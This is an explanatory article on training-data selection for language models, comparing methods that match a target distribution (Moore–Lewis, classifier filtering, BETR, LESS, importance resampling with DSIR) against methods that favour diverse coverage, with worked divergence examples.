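# Diversity in selected training sets: matching a target distribution versus covering varied data

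## What selecting a training set involves

Data selection means choosing, from a large collection called the candidate pool, the examples on which a machine-learning model will train. For a language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of a text, the pool may be a copy of much of the public web. The retained fraction is the share of the pool that ends up in the training set. Developers usually want data that resembles a target, such as the tasks the model will face, or data varied enough that the model can also handle material nobody planned for, and often they want both. These two aims sometimes conflict, depending on the selection method, the target and the pool.

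### Why developers leave data out

The most obvious reason to select data is cost, because the price of a training run grows with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, use a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered version of that pool, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens, or one to two per cent. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens of training data for one current model, less than a tenth of the unfiltered pool.

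The case for leaving data out is weaker when compute is unlimited. Mohri and his co-authors trained models on small samples of the pool, and the larger models, given enough training steps, did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that the raw pool would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, which they put near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so selection is still useful for now.

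Noise is another reason to select data. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) report that the most common 13-token sequences in the Pile, a large text corpus, were runs of repeated characters. One of them, a row of dashes, occurred 11 million times. The pool also contains duplicate documents, because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another.

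*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives figures for each step. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them using simple rules against spam, adult sites, non-English text and documents of extreme length. Of the remaining 38.7 billion or so, 67% were exact copies of other documents. Removing near-copies and repeated passages as well left 9.7 billion. *Gaperon* (2025), on a suite of English and French models, reports that removing near-copies across 99 snapshots of Common Crawl cut a different filtered web set by a comparable 80%.

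The cleaned Olmo pool, with academic papers, code and other sources added, came to 9.3 trillion tokens, and the developers trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion. They also changed the proportions, raising code from about 1.5% of the pool to 6.9% of the mix by using it roughly three times over.

### A score and a rule

Albalak et al. divide every selection method into a utility function, which scores each candidate, and a selection mechanism, which uses the scores to decide what to include. For example, the score might be the probability, according to some classifier, that a document comes from Wikipedia. One possible mechanism keeps every document that scores above 0.9. Another keeps each document with a probability equal to its score, so a document scoring 0.3 has a 30% chance of entering the training set, whereas the first mechanism would always exclude it.

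The score alone does not determine what the selected set will look like. Albalak and colleagues note that most simple text filters use fixed thresholds, and that a threshold can do harm when the data the model will face has a long tail in the scored trait, because it removes the tail entirely. More elaborate methods also differ in whether they apply a cutoff or sample at random. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring candidates. Importance resampling draws candidates at random, with probability proportional to target density divided by pool density.

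Random selection is the limiting case, in which every candidate has the same score and the developer draws uniformly from the pool. If the pool holds N documents and the developer wants k, each document has a k/N chance of being selected. Random selection takes almost no computation, and any more complex method should outperform it.

Variety is a property of a set and depends on how its members relate, as *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A second copy of a good article has the same quality as the first but adds no variety. A method that aims for variety therefore needs to score each document in relation to the others rather than on its own.

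### Matching a target

Matching means selecting a set whose distribution resembles a target distribution, the mix of data the developer wants. Developers know the target only through a sample, such as a few thousand user queries or a collection of reference articles.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Sort the documents into groups x, such as topics, and let T(x) be the share of group x in the target and S(x) its share in some other collection. Then

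KL(T || S) = Σₓ T(x) ln( T(x) / S(x) ).

The divergence KL(T || S) is the average extra surprise, measured in nats, of someone who expects the mix S and receives documents from T. It is zero only when the two mixes are identical. Swapping T and S generally gives a different number, and KL(T || S) is infinite if S has nothing from a group that T includes.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative. It compares both mixes with their midpoint M = (T + S)/2:

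JSD(T, S) = ½ KL(T || M) + ½ KL(S || M).

This gives the same value in either order and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

To illustrate the KL formula, suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 documents: 100 encyclopaedia articles, 300 news stories and 600 forum posts. The developer wants a training set that is 50% encyclopaedia, 30% news and 20% forum.

| Topic | Documents in pool | Pool share | Target share | Target share × ln(target / pool) |
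|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 100 | 10% | 50% | 0.805 |
| News | 300 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Forum | 600 | 60% | 20% | −0.220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | **0.585** |

The starting gap, KL(target || pool), is 0.585 nats. Since e^0.585 is about 1.8, a document drawn from the target is, in the geometric mean, 1.8 times as probable under the target mix as under the pool's. Nearly all of the gap comes from the pool's shortage of encyclopaedia articles.

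The calculation uses only topic shares, so a set made of 50 copies of one encyclopaedia article, 30 copies of one news story and 20 copies of one forum post would have a divergence of zero. With finer groups, the repetition would show up as a nonzero divergence, but a developer would need a larger sample to estimate the target's share in each group.

### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the selected items differ from one another. To measure it, researchers usually convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar items lie close together. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (2026) uses the smallest distance between any two selected items, and another option is the average distance over all pairs. To compute the Vendi score, researchers build a table of the similarities between all pairs, rescale its eigenvalues to sum to one,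 and exponentiate their entropy. The score is like an effective count of distinct items, so n identical items score 1 and n items with nothing in common score n.

These measures can disagree. A single duplicated pair reduces the smallest distance between examples to zero but hardly changes the average. This is one reason for curators to say which measure they use. *Position* (2024), which analysed the use of "diversity" across 135 image and text datasets, urges them to define the word and test their claims.

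None of the measures depends on a target. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for computing them, tests them on sets of 1,000 lines of text. The first set was all news, and later sets of the same size mixed in more domains. Both the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score rose at every step, as a diversity measure should, but they would have risen equally for a developer who wanted only news. *Vis-DSS* (2018) presents a toolkit for summarising collections of images, and the five most mutually different images in one collection included one of a hand covering the camera. In the three-topic example, a hundred forum posts with no two alike would make a diverse set that contains nothing from 80% of the target.

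Coverage is how much of a stated distribution lies close to at least one selected item. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, give the formal version. Fix a radius r and draw a ball of that radius around every selected item. Coverage is then the probability that a fresh draw from the distribution lands inside at least one ball:

c = P( x lies within distance r of some selected item ).

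A claim about coverage should state which data is covered, because a selected set can cover the pool well but the target distribution badly. Coverage also differs from diversity, since a few outliers can be very far apart while almost no other data lies near any of them.

Covering varied data differs from matching a target distribution, because one item is enough to cover a small region however common that region is. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found that the term "representative sample" is used for both ideas. It can mean a "miniature", which reproduces the population's proportions, or a "Noah's Ark", which needs at least one member of each kind and ignores proportions. In their tests on US census data, they treat the two as opposing qualities in a sample.

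Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* that evenly spread points may still occupy only a few of the directions available in the embedding space. For example, dots spaced evenly along a line cover the line but give a model no information about the rest of the plane.

### What a random sample gives

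Random selection reproduces the pool's proportions on average, so it tends to cover the pool well even without selecting for variety. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) measured this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. They grouped the examples of three question-answering datasets into clusters and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full data and each selected subset. Random selection gave the lowest divergence of all the methods they compared, for every dataset, both models and every retained fraction. They call this measure coverage, but it depends on the proportions of the data, so it is closer to matching with the whole pool as the target.

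Moser and colleagues say random selection works well on large datasets because a few random examples can stand in for many similar ones. They add that it tends to fall behind when the retained fraction drops below about 10%. It can also miss rare material. If 100 documents are drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, there is about a 35% chance that none of a given group of ten will be selected. Pandia's team also found random selection less dependable on Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains, where a method that took one example from each cluster did better overall.

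A random sample can cover the pool well and still be less diverse than a subset selected for diversity. Lee's team drew 500,000 documents at random from a pool of 173 million and measured their diversity with a version of the Vendi score that compares the changes each document would make to a model's parameters. The random sample scored 315, and a subset of the same size chosen to raise the score scored 489 points higher. Random sampling also doesn't bring the data closer to a separate target distribution. A random sample of 100 documents from the three-topic pool would contain about ten encyclopaedia articles, while the target calls for fifty.

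### Distribution matching and diversification

The survey by Albalak's team sorts selection methods by aim. Distribution matching methods select data with properties similar to a target distribution, which can be as definite as "English" or as vague as "high quality". Diversification methods favour varied data and remove redundancy, judging each item by its relation to the others.

The survey classifies eight kinds of pretraining filter. It counts five as pure matching: language filters, simple heuristics, quality filters, domain-specific selection and the removal of toxic text. It counts only deduplication as pure diversification, while multilingual filtering and the mixing of data sources do some of each. The classification of quality filters is perhaps the most useful, because it recognizes that a developer who keeps "good" documents is matching a target, even if no one has written the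 target down.

The survey describes diversification as making a training set smaller while still covering the full distribution, which combines what the definitions above separate. It also assumes that the best training set is the one closest to the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. On that view, variety has no value in itself, but removing repeats saves compute, and a varied set is a reasonable hedge when the developer is unsure of the target, as is usually the case in pretraining.

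### Where variety gets lost

A training set can end up narrow for three different reasons. One is the selection rule. Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores, which estimate how hard an example is for a model to learn, and kept the examples each one ranked highest. All five gave subsets further from the full data than a random draw did.

The choice of target can also make the selected data less diverse, even when the selection rule works well. When Ma and colleagues ran DSIR, an importance-resampling method, with Wikipedia and books as its target, the selected web text narrowed to those two domains. DSIR matched the target as intended, but the target represented very little of the web.

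The remaining cause is repetition in the pool, which can be a problem even when the rule and the target are both right. In a uniform draw, a page with a thousand copies has a thousand chances of being selected. Deduplication fixes this, but it doesn't help with a harsh rule or a narrow target.

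## Ranking candidates by closeness to the target

The most direct way to match a target distribution is to score each candidate by its closeness to the target sample and select the top k. Researchers have changed the measure of closeness many times since 2010, but the ranking step has stayed much the same.

### Comparing two language models

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted a model of European Parliament proceedings. They had 48 million tokens of the proceedings and a pool of 3.4 billion tokens from Gigaword, an archive of news text. They trained one small language model on the proceedings and another on a random sample of Gigaword of about the same size. For each Gigaword sentence s they computed the cross-entropy under both models, meaning the average surprise per word, and took the difference:

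score(s) = H_target(s) − H_pool(s).

They selected every sentence whose score fell below a cutoff.

The subtraction matters because some sentences are easy for any model to predict. For example, a bland sentence might have a cross-entropy of 5 bits per word under both models, while a sentence about fishing quotas has 7 under the parliamentary model and 10 under the news model. The bland sentence ranks first by target cross-entropy alone, but the fishing sentence ranks first by the difference, with −3 against 0.

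Moore and Lewis justify the score with Bayes' rule. If the pool contains a hidden portion with the same distribution as the target, the probability that a sentence s belongs to that portion is proportional to P(s | target) / P(s | pool). The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the sentence's length. Without the division, the log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, so it favoured very short sentences and did not select significantly better data than random selection.

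Moore and Lewis then trained 4-gram models, which predict each word from the three before it, on the selected text and measured perplexity on held-out proceedings. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and lower is better. Training on all of Gigaword gave a perplexity of 135, and random subsets always did worse. Ranking by target cross-entropy alone reached 124 with 36% of the pool, and the difference score reached 101 with less than 7%. They did not test whether the better language model improved a translation system, which was its intended use.

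The score ranks the candidates but does not determine k, the number to select. Moore and Lewis tried eight cutoffs and compared the resulting models on held-out target text, in effect choosing k by experiment.

### Classifier scores and a noisy threshold

A classifier can replace the two language models. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of target and pool texts gives each text the score T/(T + P), where T and P are the text's probabilities under the target and the pool. This score increases with the density ratio T/P, so both rank candidates in the same order.

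OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for its language model GPT-3 with a classifier, trained with curated collections such as WebText, Wikipedia and web books as positive examples and raw Common Crawl as negative ones (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). For each document, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally large ones. They kept the document if the number exceeded one minus the document's classifier score, rather than applying a fixed cutoff.

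With the random generator that Brown's team used, the chance of keeping a document is (2 − score)^−α, where a larger α makes the filter stricter. They chose α = 9, which always keeps a document scoring 1, keeps one scoring 0.9 42% of the time, one scoring 0.5 2.6% of the time, and one scoring 0 about once in 500 times. They wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were out of distribution, and set α so that the scores of the filtered data would resemble those of WebText.

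Raising α greatly reduces the fraction of text kept. *The Pile* (2021), which applied the same rule with a different classifier, reports keeping 59% of its Common Crawl sample at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. Its developers chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

### What a ranking leaves out

In the three-topic pool, suppose the scoring model recognises topics perfectly and nothing else. Encyclopaedia articles are 50% of the target and 10% of the pool, a target-to-pool ratio of 5. The ratio is 1 for news and one third for forum posts. Every encyclopaedia article therefore outranks every news story, and every news story outranks every forum post, even though the target contains all three topics.

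| Selection | Encyclopaedia | News | Forum | KL(target \|\| selected) | KL(selected \|\| target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| Top 200 | 50% | 50% | 0% | infinite | 0.26 |
| Top 500 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Noisy threshold, α = 9 (about 37 documents) | 68% | 21% | 11% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Whole pool, or an average random sample | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.50 |

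Keeping 100 documents gives a set made entirely of encyclopaedia articles, even though they make up only half the target. The pool has enough documents to match the target with 50 articles, 30 news stories and 20 forum posts, but the ranking misses this mix because it scores each document separately. The average log ratio is 1.61 for the all-encyclopaedia set and 0.585 for the matched set, so the matched set scores worse. Replacing a forum post with an unused encyclopaedia article always raises the total score, however many articles the set already holds.

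Ranking selects text resembling the part of the target that the score rates highest. Ranking by likelihood under the target model favours the target's most common kind of text, whereas ranking by the density ratio favours its most distinctive kind. In this example, both are encyclopaedia articles.

The table's last two columns differ most for sets with a missing topic. KL(target || selected) averages over documents drawn from the target. News makes up 30% of the target, and the selected set gives it a probability of zero, so the term 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0) is infinite. KL(selected || target) averages over the selected documents instead, so a missing topic adds nothing to the sum. The result is ln 2, or 0.69, which comes entirely from encyclopaedia articles being twice as common as they are in the target. In general, a set drawn entirely from one group x has a divergence of ln(1 / T(x)) in this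 direction, however many other groups it omits.

A developer who cares about omissions needs the KL divergence with the target as its first argument. A model's test loss also contains the divergence in this direction. In *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Axelrod (2017) splits a model's cross-entropy on target text into the target's own entropy, which no selection method can change, and KL(target || model). In practice, the penalty for a missing topic is large but finite, because a language model trained only on encyclopaedia articles still gives forum posts a small probability.

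The reverse direction does contain some reward for variety. It can be written as

KL(selected || target) = average of ln(1 / T(x)) over the selected set − entropy of the selected set.

Ranking by target likelihood reduces the first term but ignores the second, the entropy, which is larger for a more varied set. For 100 encyclopaedia articles, the first term is 0.69 and the entropy is zero. For the matched set, both terms are 1.03 and cancel exactly. A likelihood ranking still picks the articles because it uses only the first term, which is lower for them.

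The noisy threshold does much better on both measures in this example because it keeps some news and forum text. It still over-represents encyclopaedia articles, since a document's chance of being kept falls more steeply than the density ratio. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes the rule as a relaxed version of a hard threshold. The rule is a partial step towards importance resampling.

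### Scoring the whole set

Axelrod likewise objects that Moore and Lewis's method selects sentences that are "well-liked" by the target model without guaranteeing that they cover the target. He adds that the method can't rank sentences when the pool and target have the same distribution, because every sentence then scores zero.

His alternative builds the selected set one sentence at a time. At each step it adds the sentence that most reduces the cross-entropy of the target text under a simple word-frequency model of everything selected so far. The change from adding a sentence is the sum of a penalty and a gain:

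ΔH = ln( (W + w) / W ) + Σᵥ T(v) ln( C(v) / (C(v) + c(v)) ).

Here W is the number of words already selected, w is the length of the new sentence, T(v) is the share of word v in the target, and C(v) and c(v) are the counts of v in the selected set and in the new sentence. The penalty is positive and grows with the length of the new sentence. The gain is negative and is largest in magnitude for words that are common in the target and rare in the selected set.

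For example, suppose the selected set has 1,000 words and a new sentence has ten. The penalty for adding the sentence is about 0.010. A word that makes up 1% of the target and has appeared only once in the set contributes a gain of −0.007, so a sentence with two such words is worth adding. If the word has already appeared 50 times, it contributes only −0.0002. The value of a sentence therefore depends on what the set already contains, and selection can stop when no remaining sentence has a gain that outweighs its penalty.

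*GIO* (Everaert and Potts, 2023) applies the same idea to embeddings. It minimises KL(target || selected), estimated from the distances between nearby points. Trying every candidate at every step would be too slow, so the method first groups the data into clusters (1,500 in the main experiments) and works with the cluster centres. At each step, gradient descent finds the position where one extra point would reduce the divergence most. The method then adds the nearest unused cluster centre and repeats until the divergence starts to rise. The final training set contains every document in the chosen clusters.

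Small tests by Everaert and Potts show how GIO differs from similarity search, which retrieves the candidates nearest to each target example. When they drew the pool and the target from the same distribution, GIO selected 96% of the pool. When they placed the pool very far from the target, GIO selected nothing, whereas a top-k rule would still have selected k candidates. They also arranged target points in a circle and spread candidates evenly over the plane. GIO picked mostly points inside the circle, while similarity search also picked many just outside it.

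The larger tests were on translation. For English to French, Everaert and Potts used about 12,000 sentences from earlier test sets as the target, and GIO selected 5.6 million of 35 million sentence pairs. The resulting model scored 41.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A random subset of the same size scored 40.0, and the full data scored 41.8. When GIO instead added to a random quarter of the pool, for 14 million pairs in total, the score rose to 42.2, above that of the full data. Part of that rise came from having more data, since random selection also improved, to 41.4. For English to German, no GIO subset beat the full data, and when selection started from an empty set, a keyword-search baseline did better than GIO.

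Lower divergence usually went with a better model in these tests, but not always. In the English-to-French tests that started from an empty set, a pruning method that ignores the target had a lower estimated divergence than GIO (152 against 156), but its model scored only 40.3. Everaert and Potts also warn that a narrow target sample could leave the model weak on other inputs, and they suggest starting from a random subset as one safeguard.

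*CRAFT* (2026) gets the proportions right by construction. It groups the target's source sentences into clusters and gives each cluster the same share of the selection budget as it has in the target. In the three-topic example this would give exactly 50, 30 and 20 documents. The method rests on splitting the divergence into two parts:

KL(target || selected) = KL between the cluster shares + mismatch within clusters.

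Proportional allocation makes the first part almost zero. If the densities vary smoothly, the upper bound on the second part shrinks as the clusters get smaller. But smaller clusters leave the developer with fewer target examples for estimating each cluster's share.

Within each cluster, CRAFT ranks candidates by how close their translations are to the target sample's translations of sentences in that cluster. It measures this closeness between cluster centres so that the chosen translations do not all gather around a single point. CRAFT uses proportional matching to decide how many candidates to take from each cluster, and this ranking to decide which ones.

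The experiment fine-tuned a translation model on 20,000 English–Hindi sentence pairs selected from a pool of millions. CRAFT scored 43.34 BLEU, against about 30 for random selection. A version that matched the cluster proportions but chose at random within clusters scored only 32.69, so matching the proportions did little by itself. That version also clustered the source and target sentences together instead of separately, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the missing ranking. TAROT, which selects points to minimise their optimal transport distance to the target points, scored higher than CRAFT at 45.61 but took 2.8 times as long to select the data.

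### Close to any example or close to the average

A target sample contains many examples, so a ranking method needs a definition of closeness to the whole set. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). Their target is a set of more than 14,000 questions from the training portions of ten standard benchmarks, with equal numbers from each so that large benchmarks do not dominate.

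BETR begins with a random sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and embeds them together with the benchmark questions. For each question, it ranks all the sampled documents by similarity. Each document's score is its best rank for any question. Since similarity searches over billions of documents would take too much compute, Mizrahi's team trained a FastText classifier, a fast model based on word counts, to distinguish the top 10% of the sample from the rest. They ran this classifier over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

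Using the best rank lets each question select its own documents. In the main setting, a document reached the top 10% only if it ranked in the top 0.002% for at least one question, which in a sample of 10 million means the 200 documents nearest to that question. The selected set is therefore roughly the combined neighbourhoods of 14,000 points, so BETR comes much closer to covering the target than a single ranking would. Mizrahi and colleagues call it an implicit form of distribution matching. They also tried explicit matching, including optimal transport, but found ranking simpler and easier to scale.

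Each variant was tested by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens and averaging its accuracy over the ten benchmarks. Average accuracy was 56.0 with unfiltered data, 62.2 when documents were scored by closeness to the nearest question, and 58.2 when they were scored by average closeness to all questions. A document moderately similar to every question gets a high average score, but it may not be much use for any particular question.

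Replacing the target questions with averages had a similar effect. Using one target point per question scored 62.2, one average point per cluster of questions scored 60.3 to 60.6, and one average point per benchmark scored 59.5. A single average over all the questions scored 58.3, which lost nearly two thirds of the gain that one point per question gave over unfiltered data. The average of a chemistry question and a question about everyday objects lies between the two, and the documents nearest to it may be about neither.

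Mizrahi's team also trained FastText to separate benchmark questions from web text, much as Brown's team had separated curated text from Common Crawl for GPT-3. This classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the data it selected gave only 59.7, compared with 62.3 for the classifier trained on BETR's rankings, which was right about 75% of the time. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that telling questions from web pages is too easy to teach the classifier useful features. A plausible reason is that exam questions differ from web pages in ways unrelated to their content, and a ranking based on those differences would favour pages formatted like exams.

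Across a range of training budgets, training on data selected by BETR took about a fifth of the compute needed with unfiltered data to reach the same accuracy on the targeted benchmarks (a compute multiplier of 4.7). Performance on other benchmarks depended on which benchmarks BETR targeted. The best fraction of the data to keep rose with the training budget.

### Closeness measured by gradients

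Two texts can be similar in wording and still teach a model different things. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, measure closeness by the effect on the model instead. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how small changes to the parameters would change that loss, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If a model with parameters θ takes one training step of size η on a candidate z, its loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

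−η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩.

The inner product is large when the two gradients point the same way, so training on a candidate with a large value should improve performance on the target example.

The gradients depend on the state of the model during training, which in turn depends on the data selected. Xia's team therefore began with a warm-up, training the model for four passes over a random 5% of the pool and saving a checkpoint after each pass. At each checkpoint, they compressed the gradients to 8,192 numbers per example and compared candidates with the average gradient of each target subtask. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient vector, because shorter texts tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate, as short sentences did in Moore and Lewis's undivided score. A candidate's final score is its highest similarity to any subtask, summed over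 the checkpoints, and LESS keeps the top 5%.

The pool held about 270,000 instructions with answers. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the selected 5% and scored it on three tests. On multilingual question answering, LESS scored 56.2, against 52.7 for a random 5% and 54.0 for the whole pool. On exam questions and reasoning puzzles, it beat random selection by 3.7 and 2.6 points but scored below the whole pool. For a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on words or embeddings retrieved Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS retrieved an example of the same task in English.

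Taking the highest similarity protects variety less in LESS than in BETR. BETR ranks documents separately for each question, so each question has its own top-ranked document. LESS compares similarity values across subtasks, so a subtask whose similarities are generally low could end up with few examples or none. Another limitation, which Xia and colleagues acknowledge, is that LESS treats the effects of examples as additive. Two identical copies of an example therefore get the same high score, as if the second would help as much as the first.

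The warm-up also affects the results considerably. LESS averaged 49.3 over the three tests with the standard warm-up but only 46.2 without any, close to random selection's 46.0. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, ran LESS with six different warm-up sets and kept the pool, the target examples and the scoring rule the same. The overlap between the top 500 candidates from any two runs ranged from 7.0% to 67.4%, with a median of 42.4%. Scores on the multilingual question-answering test ranged from 57.35 to 62.57. Training on the whole pool scored 62.25, so the warm-up data alone could determine whether selection did better than using the whole pool.

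Their remedy, called TACS, warms up the model by fine-tuning it briefly on the target sample. It then ranks candidates by how much their loss falls between the first checkpoint and the last, as a fraction of its starting value, with the largest drops first. Yang and colleagues note the resemblance to Moore and Lewis's method, which also compares loss before and after adaptation to the target but uses two separately trained models.

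Averaged over four pools, TACS scored 60.9 on multilingual question answering, compared with 59.7 for LESS and 48.1 for random selection. It used 69% less computing time than LESS for selection. On the other two tests, exam questions and reasoning puzzles, every selection method averaged slightly below the model with no fine-tuning, so these results give little reason to prefer any method.

When the warm-up uses the target sample, the ranking no longer depends on a random sample of the pool, but it depends more on the target sample, which had only nine examples in the multilingual test. Yang and colleagues say that candidates may score too low if they teach something the sample omits. The ranking also still scores each candidate separately. For a simplified linear model, Yang and colleagues prove that the score is highest for a candidate that would move the parameters exactly where the target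 sample moved them. They also prove that among candidates that would move the parameters in roughly the right direction, the score falls with any sideways movement. If the model trained on two candidates with opposite sideways movements, those movements would cancel out, but each candidate still gets a lower score.

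## Sampling candidates in proportion to target weights

Top-k selection uses the density ratio only to put candidates in order. Importance resampling uses the same ratio as a weight in a lottery. A document from group x gets the weight

w(x) = T(x) / P(x),

where T(x) and P(x) are the group's shares of the target and the pool. The chance that a document wins a draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all the documents in the lottery.

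In the three-topic pool, encyclopaedia articles have a weight of 5, news stories 1 and forum posts 1/3. The 100 articles together weigh 500, the 300 stories 300 and the 600 posts 200. The first draw therefore yields an article with probability 50%, a story with probability 30% and a post with probability 20%, which matches the target distribution. The same holds for any pool that contains every group in the target, because a group has N × P(x) members in a pool of N documents, each with weight T(x)/P(x), so its total weight is N × T(x).

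### Drawing without replacement

If the developer puts each document back after drawing it, 100 draws match the target on average, but the set contains repeats. The 50 or so encyclopaedia draws would include only about 39 different articles. Selection methods usually draw without replacement to avoid this, but the average then no longer matches the target exactly. Each article drawn removes a weight of 5 from the pool, so the encyclopaedia's share of the remaining weight shrinks. A set of 100 documents drawn this way contains about 44 articles, 33 stories and 23 posts on average, and the count for each topic typically varies by about four between sets.

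| Documents drawn | Encyclopaedia | News | Forum | KL(target \|\| selected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 33 | 23 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 75 | 72 | 53 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 100 | 207 | 193 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 (whole pool) | 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.585 |

With 100 documents, the average mix has a divergence of 0.007 from the target, compared with 0.585 for the pool and infinity for the top 100. A draw of 500 cannot match the target, because that would take 250 encyclopaedia articles and the pool has only 100. Sampling takes nearly all 100 and fills the rest with news and forum posts. The lowest possible divergence for a set of 500 is 0.22, and the top 500 by density ratio has 0.25, so at that size the choice between sampling and ranking makes little difference.

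Developers can draw without replacement in a single step, using a method called the Gumbel top-k trick. For each document, the computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

score = ln w − ln(−ln U).

It then keeps the k documents with the highest scores. The added term is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) prove in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* that this gives the same result as drawing documents one at a time and rescaling the remaining probabilities after each draw. One document outscores another with probability equal to its share of their combined weight, so a given forum post outscores a given encyclopaedia article one time in 16. The method needs one pass through the pool and memory for only the best k documents so far. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions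 for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) compares the method to reservoir sampling, an older technique for sampling from a stream of data.

Kool and colleagues also note that a document's chance of being selected is not proportional to its weight. When k equals the size of the pool, for example, every document is selected. In the draw of 100, an encyclopaedia article has a 44% chance of selection and a news story 11%, so the article is four times as likely to be selected even though its weight is five times as large. The distortion shrinks as the pool grows relative to k. With a pool ten times as large, a draw of 100 would average 49.5 articles, 30.3 stories and 20.2 posts.

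### The price of matching

The largest set that matches this target exactly has 200 documents, the size of the pool divided by the largest weight, M. A developer could build such a set by keeping every article, one news story in five and one forum post in 15. This is rejection sampling. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) call it wasteful in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* because it uses an average of M candidates for each one it keeps.

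Another option is to train on the whole pool and multiply each document's loss by its weight. This is importance weighting. It discards nothing, but a few heavy documents then have most of the influence. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the three-topic pool, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,867 (2,500 for the encyclopaedia, 300 for news and 67 for the forum). The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,867, or about 349. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) describes this quantity as the number of direct samples from the target that would give an estimate with about the same variance, so the 1,000 pool documents give about as precise an estimate as 349 documents from the target. If the target were 90% encyclopaedia, 5% news and 5% forum, the effective sample size would be only about 123.

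Cortes and colleagues explain why this number matters for learning. The average squared weight over the pool equals

d₂ = Σₓ T(x)² / P(x),

which is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the KL divergence that responds more strongly to large ratios. Here d₂ is 2.867, and the effective sample size is the pool size divided by d₂. For a finite family of H models, losses between 0 and 1, and m training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every model's true loss on the target exceeds its weighted training loss by at most

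2ML / (3m) + √(2 d₂ L / m), where L = ln H + ln(1/δ).

When m is large, the square-root term dominates, and it depends on m only through m/d₂. The guarantee is then about as strong as one from 349 unweighted target examples. Proofs also give a lower bound on the error. Under some conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that some model's weighted loss is wrong by at least √((d₂ − 1) / (4m)), so a better proof could not remove the dependence on d₂. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) derives bounds for other choices of weight, and the same effective sample size appears in them.

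The problem is worst when the pool has very little of what the target needs. In one simulation by Cortes's team, the pool's data had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the target's, and a classifier trained with exact importance weights was still wrong almost half the time after 5,000 examples. With a ratio of 0.75, it learned quickly. Capping the largest weights, a common remedy, had no effect until the cap reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. The classifier learned faster than with exact weights when the examples were sorted into bands by weight and each was given its band's average. Using a single band is the same as unweighted training, so the number of bands controls how closely the training data matches the target, and a looser match can work better than an exact one.

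These results concern weighting, not resampling. Resampling also discards documents, so it generally loses more statistical efficiency, although the smaller set takes less compute to train on.

### How DSIR estimates the weights

The topic example assumes that the developer knows each group's share of the target and the pool. Almost every real document is unique, so nobody can estimate its probability directly. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), which represents each document by its word counts and estimates the weights from those.

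DSIR lists the single words and the pairs of adjacent words in a text. A hash function, which turns any string into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets. For example, "cats chase mice" gives three words and two pairs, so five items, and two of them may land in the same bucket by accident. The text's features are its counts z[j] in each bucket j. DSIR then measures how often each bucket occurs in the target sample, γ_T[j], and in the pool, γ_P[j]. If every item occurs independently, the log weight of a text is

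ln w = Σⱼ z[j] × ln( γ_T[j] / γ_P[j] ).

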